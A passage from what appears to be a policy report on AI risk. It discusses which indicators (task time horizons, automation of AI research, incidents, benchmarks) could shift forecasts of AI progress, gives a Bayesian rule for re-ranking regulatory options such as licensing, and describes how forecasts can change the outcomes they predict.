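None of the near-term questions that the forecasters rated in detail has reached its 2030 deadline. A question can resolve early only if the event happens, and McCaslin and colleagues plan their follow-up for when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative indicators, and extinction conditional on each. A government choosing in 2026 with a five-year horizon would get an answer in 2030 too late to guide its first choice.

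### Indicators available now

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessing a policy, including AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be evidence against the assumptions behind longer timelines.

METR's time horizons are the obvious measure for the first trigger, but METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two weeks of full-time work is about 80 hours, so the measure can show that systems are approaching the trigger but not whether they have reached it. Until longer tests exist, an analyst should enter a result above 16 hours as "at least 16" and not extend the curve through it.

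The share of research done by AI systems bears more directly on whether progress will accelerate, but outsiders can't easily check it. Sarma and colleagues note that the best data, such as internal productivity figures and records of code changes, belong to the companies, whose researchers have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. A company may also hesitate to publish these data if its competitors don't. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since developers may need more automation just to keep up the current pace. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic measures progress itself, but its range includes both a modest acceleration and a very large one.

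Incidents are the evidence most likely to persuade sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute found that theoretical arguments seldom moved them but that real-world demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would. A raw count of incidents can mislead, because wider use and better reporting raise it even if AI systems are no more dangerous. An analyst should compare incidents with the amount of use, and record whether evaluators had spotted the danger beforehand. If they missed it, the analyst may need to change both the model weights and the estimate of what evaluation capacity achieves.

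Benchmarks go out of date quickly. Sarma and colleagues list ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, among the tasks on which AI systems remain well below expert level, but elsewhere they report February 2026 scores of roughly 85% and 70% for two systems. The mismatch may be there because language models did most of the drafting, with researchers directing and checking. Sarma and colleagues recommend following several indicators in real time, since annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

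An indicator also helps to choose between the models only if they predict different values for it. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected AI to reach a human level by 2030, and the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. The accuracy of that forecast supports short timelines only to the extent that people with longer timelines would have predicted the benchmark scores less well.

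### A rule for redoing the ranking

Before an observation arrives, the analyst should write down how probable it is under each model. When it arrives, the analyst applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the fast-progress model's odds by the observation's probability under that model and dividing by its probability under the others.

With equal weights, the odds on the fast-progress model are 1 to 2. Suppose new evidence is equally likely under the other two models, so their weights stay equal to each other. Licensing replaces staged rules at the top of the ranking once the fast-progress model's weight passes 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, which requires evidence more than three times as likely under that model as under the others. For evaluation capacity to rank first, the evidence has to be about nine times as likely under the other two models as under the fast-progress model.

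With only the original three options, evidence 1.2 times as likely under the other models would be enough to move licensing out of first place. A government that relied on that narrow lead could change course with every new benchmark.

If the indicator described earlier appears, the odds quadruple, which raises the weight from 33% to 67% and puts licensing ahead by 1 point. If it doesn't appear, the weight falls to 11% and staged rules stay first. But changing a law takes a lot of effort. If that effort takes 2 points off licensing's score, licensing is worth adopting only above a weight of 73%, so this indicator alone isn't enough to justify the change.

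A workable rule is to redo the ranking whenever the evidence moves a weight past a switching point, a new estimate of cost or harm could reverse the order, or someone proposes a credible new option or model. Under this rule, the government changes the policy only if the new top option's lead over the current one exceeds the cost of changing. Several benchmark gains from one advance in training should count as one observation. The government should also schedule regular reviews, because an expected event that fails to happen is evidence too, but rarely makes the news.

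This rule fits RAND's caution about automatic tripwires. Crossing a threshold obliges the government to rerun the comparison, but people still judge what the threshold means and what to do about it. If a staged law has its own automatic triggers, the review can check whether they still make sense.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of rapid progress can speed progress up by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can slow it down. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule the industry worked to keep. When a forecast comes true this way, its success is weak evidence that its author understood the underlying process, though any danger it predicted is just as real.

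Acting on a warning can also prevent the event it predicts. Suppose the fast-progress model has a weight of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each, so the government chooses licensing from the original three options. Suppose also that licensing halves the chance of the event, unlike in the main example, and that five years pass without the event.

An analyst who scores the original forecasts would use probabilities for this outcome of 0.40 from the fast-progress model, 0.80 from the panel and 0.95 from the base-rate model, which would reduce the fast-progress model's weight to 23%. This would be a mistake, because with licensing in force the probabilities were 0.70, 0.90 and 0.975, which put the weight at 33%. With the original losses, licensing ranks first after the correct update but evaluation capacity ranks first after the mistaken one, so the mistake could lead the government to repeal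 the licensing law because it had worked.

To avoid this, forecasters should state beforehand what they expect with and without each option, and the analyst should score only the forecast for the option adopted. Quantities that the policy barely affects can also help test the models. If licensing applies only to releases, for example, analysts can still use the length of tasks that AI systems complete inside laboratories to check how the models represent technical progress.

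Forecasters also influence one another. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because a change of mind among trusted colleagues would signal surprising new information. If so, the analyst should look for that information and count it only once.
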